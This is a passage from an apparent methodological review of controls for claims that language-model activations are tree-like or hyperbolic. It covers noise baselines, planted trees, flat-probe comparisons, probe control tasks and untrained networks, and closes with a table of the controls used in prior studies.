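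Single tokens with very large norms could also affect the result. Suppose the first token is 100 times as far from the other tokens as they are from one another. Under the stated formula, the triangle inequality then keeps delta below about 1 per cent of the diameter, whereas the plateau is high. But under the largest-minus-smallest version, two extreme tokens close to each other would give values near 1. One extreme token would do the same if the program could draw it twice in the same foursome, and the example would then give about 0.995. In either case, the drop at the end could occur because the extreme tokens shrink in the final layer.

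This explanation is a guess, but it could easily be tested by removing the first token or scaling all activations to the same length in every layer. Yang and colleagues tried other distance measures only when comparing the final layers of the code and base models. The paper doesn't link to any code, and no correction seems to have appeared. Until someone explains the values, readers can't rely on them or on the finding that final layers are more tree-like than middle ones.

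### Noise with the same covariance

Noise with the same covariance as the activations shows how much apparent structure comes from the number of coordinates and from the unequal variance along different directions. Given n activations x₁ to xₙ with mean m, one can make a noise vector as

m + (g₁(x₁ − m) + … + gₙ(xₙ − m))/√n,

where the g's are new random numbers from the standard normal distribution. The noise then has, on average, the same principal components as the activations but no clusters or branches. The researcher makes 99 such datasets, each as large as the original, and computes the same score for all of them. If the real data score as more tree-like than all 99, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 per cent.

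The same comparison applies to visualizations. Points at nearly equal distances from each other fit a hyperbolic plane better than a flat one even without a hierarchy, so a better hyperbolic fit is evidence of hierarchy only if its advantage over the flat fit is larger on the real activations than on the noise.

Normally distributed noise does not contain extreme tokens. To include them, one can project the activations onto their principal components and shuffle the scores on each component separately among the items. This preserves each component's spread and outliers but breaks up the combinations of scores across components.

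### Planted trees and planted non-trees

If activations score better than noise, they have some structure, but it could be just a few separate clusters. Testing the procedure on data with a known shape helps to identify the structure. To test it on a tree, the researcher builds one from random link directions, as Coenen and colleagues describe, adds noise, and runs the whole procedure. If the procedure misses this tree, its failure to find one in real activations is only weak evidence that none is there.

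Planted trees also show a realistic score. Only the squared distances match the tree in this construction, so four nodes in a row have a delta of 2.8 per cent of the diameter instead of zero.

Planted non-trees should include shapes that people could mistake for a hierarchy, such as separate clusters that don't form larger groups, a ring, or a single line from low to high. The activations count as hierarchical only if their scores are clearly closer to those of the planted trees than to those of any other shape. To check a plot of the activations, the researcher can mix it with plots of the planted shapes and ask people who don't know which is which to pick out the hierarchies.

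### A flat version of equal size

A hyperbolic map or probe may succeed because of its loss, number of parameters or non-linear layers. To rule these out, the researcher trains a second version with the same inputs, dimensions, parameters and losses, changing only the distance formula. Each version needs its own tuning, since a learning rate or scale that suits one may not suit the other. It would be evidence for curvature if the hyperbolic version had a lower error on new data, by more than the variation between repeated training runs. Its advantage should also shrink as the curvature approaches zero, as it did for the Poincaré probe of Chen and colleagues.

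This control can show that a task doesn't need curvature, as it did for ordering activations by entropy in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*. Raising the flat version's dimension until it performs as well as the curved one also shows how many dimensions the curvature saves.

A hyperbolic probe's advantage over a flat one is not evidence of a tree. In his study of logical reasoning, Raj gave the flat and hyperbolic probes five dimensions each and compared two 28-layer models with the same architecture, so the comparison is well matched in size. However, the 1,000 logic problems are linear chains of one to five steps, so the labels contain no branches for either probe to find.

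### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A flexible probe can memorize its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by training the probe on a control task with random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assign each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it keeps wherever it appears. For sentence structure, they randomly choose whether each word always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The probe can do well on these tasks only by memorizing each word's label. Their selectivity score is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

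They tested probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo. The hidden layer of the two-layer networks had 1,000 units by default.

| Probe for parts of speech | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two-layer network gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the random one, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the activations. The hyperbolic probes in HyperGuide and the entropy-steering experiments are also two-layer networks, so this control would be particularly useful for them. The control can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

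*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for looking nothing like language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same control label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had rated as highly selective still got 74 per cent of the random tags right. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. Activations usually encode which word they belong to, which makes the control task easier. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which reflects the effort needed to learn the task as well as the final accuracy.

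The simplest control for a hierarchy keeps the shape of the tree but assigns the items to its nodes at random. If the hyperbolic probe outperforms the flat probe by as much on this shuffled tree as on the real one, the improvement comes from the hyperbolic probe's capacity.

Shuffling labels within groups tests whether a probe is just picking up which group a state belongs to. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run of the model will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the chain of reasoning, so one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better with the real labels, with an average difference in AUROC of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and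 1 is perfect separation.

Researchers could shuffle depth labels in the same way among tokens at the same position to address the shortcut in the H-probe experiments. Shuffling among words of similar frequency would help with taxonomies, and with results such as the hyperbolic characteristics that *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* reports in token embeddings. If a probe still orders depth correctly among equally common words, frequency can't be the whole explanation.

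### An untrained network

Even with random weights, a network's activations can reflect its architecture and the repeated words and token positions in its input. To control for this, the researcher runs the same prompts through several randomly initialized, untrained copies of the network and repeats the whole analysis, including the training of any probe. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks' results can come from learning.

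Yang and colleagues describe their small control of this kind as initial evidence that their measurements depend on the learned weights, but don't report the values. An untrained network may also lack the extreme tokens of a trained one, so the researcher should compare the two networks' activation lengths before attributing a difference to hierarchy.

### Recentring, restarts and scores

Repeating the optimization from different random starts tests whether an arrangement depends on where the optimizer began. The same arrangement can appear shifted or rotated, so comparing the distances between items is easier than comparing the pictures. A grouping that appears in almost every run is worth examining, while one that appears in only a few probably reflects the starting positions. Repeating the analysis on different samples of prompts tests whether the grouping depends on the choice of data.

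Recentring tests claims about depth. The researcher places each of several plausible roots, such as the mean, the most general word and the innermost point, at the centre in turn and checks how the order of points by distance from the centre changes. If the order depends on the choice of root, the picture is evidence of depth only if the researcher had a reason to choose its root before seeing the result.

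Scores beside a plot show how much of the data it preserves. De Bodt and colleagues use the share of each point's 10 nearest neighbours that remain neighbours in the plot, and the correlation between distances in the data and in the plot. In their tests, t-SNE did best on the first measure, and PCA and multidimensional scaling did best on the second, so one score is not enough. They also warn that the scores are hard to interpret alone, because the best achievable score is usually unknown. Scores for a flat plot and for covariance-matched noise would provide a basis for comparison.

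For a Poincaré disk, the neighbour score should be reported twice, once with hyperbolic distance and once with distance on the page, to show how much of the preserved structure viewers can see.

### Controls in the main studies

None of the studies in the table appears to have used noise with matched covariance.

| Study | Data | Flat version of the same method | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
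| Poincaré maps (Klimovskaia and colleagues) | Single cells | No | Simulated cells, random restarts, ranking scores |
| h-MDS (De Sa and colleagues) | Graphs | Yes, each at its best dimension | Known trees, a graph far from a tree |
| Bayesian scaling (Liu and colleagues) | Simulated points, graphs, gene activity | Yes, on simulations and WordNet | Known distances, uncertainty intervals |
| Hyperbolic t-SNE (Xia) | Images, cells, WordNet | Yes, on planted trees | Planted trees, neighbour scores |
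| CO-SNE | Hyperbolic features, cells | Only with different input distances | Synthetic clusters, removal of each loss |
| Poincaré probe (Chen and colleagues) | Language models | Yes | Inputs with little or no syntax, varied curvature |
| Entropy steering (*Hesitation Has a Geometry*) | Language models | Yes | A fixed steering direction |
| HyperGuide | Language models | Yes | Removal of each loss, swapped and reversed directions |
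| H-probes (Dawes and colleagues) | Language models | Flat probes only | Shuffled nodes, removal of random directions |
| Logic puzzles (Raj) | Language models | Yes | A model without specialized reasoning training |
| Hyperbolicity atlas (Yang and colleagues) | Language models | No map or probe | An untrained network, prompt length |
| Image and text models (Kim and colleagues) | Hyperbolic features | No, but measured how flat the features are | Shuffled pairs, removal of the cone loss |
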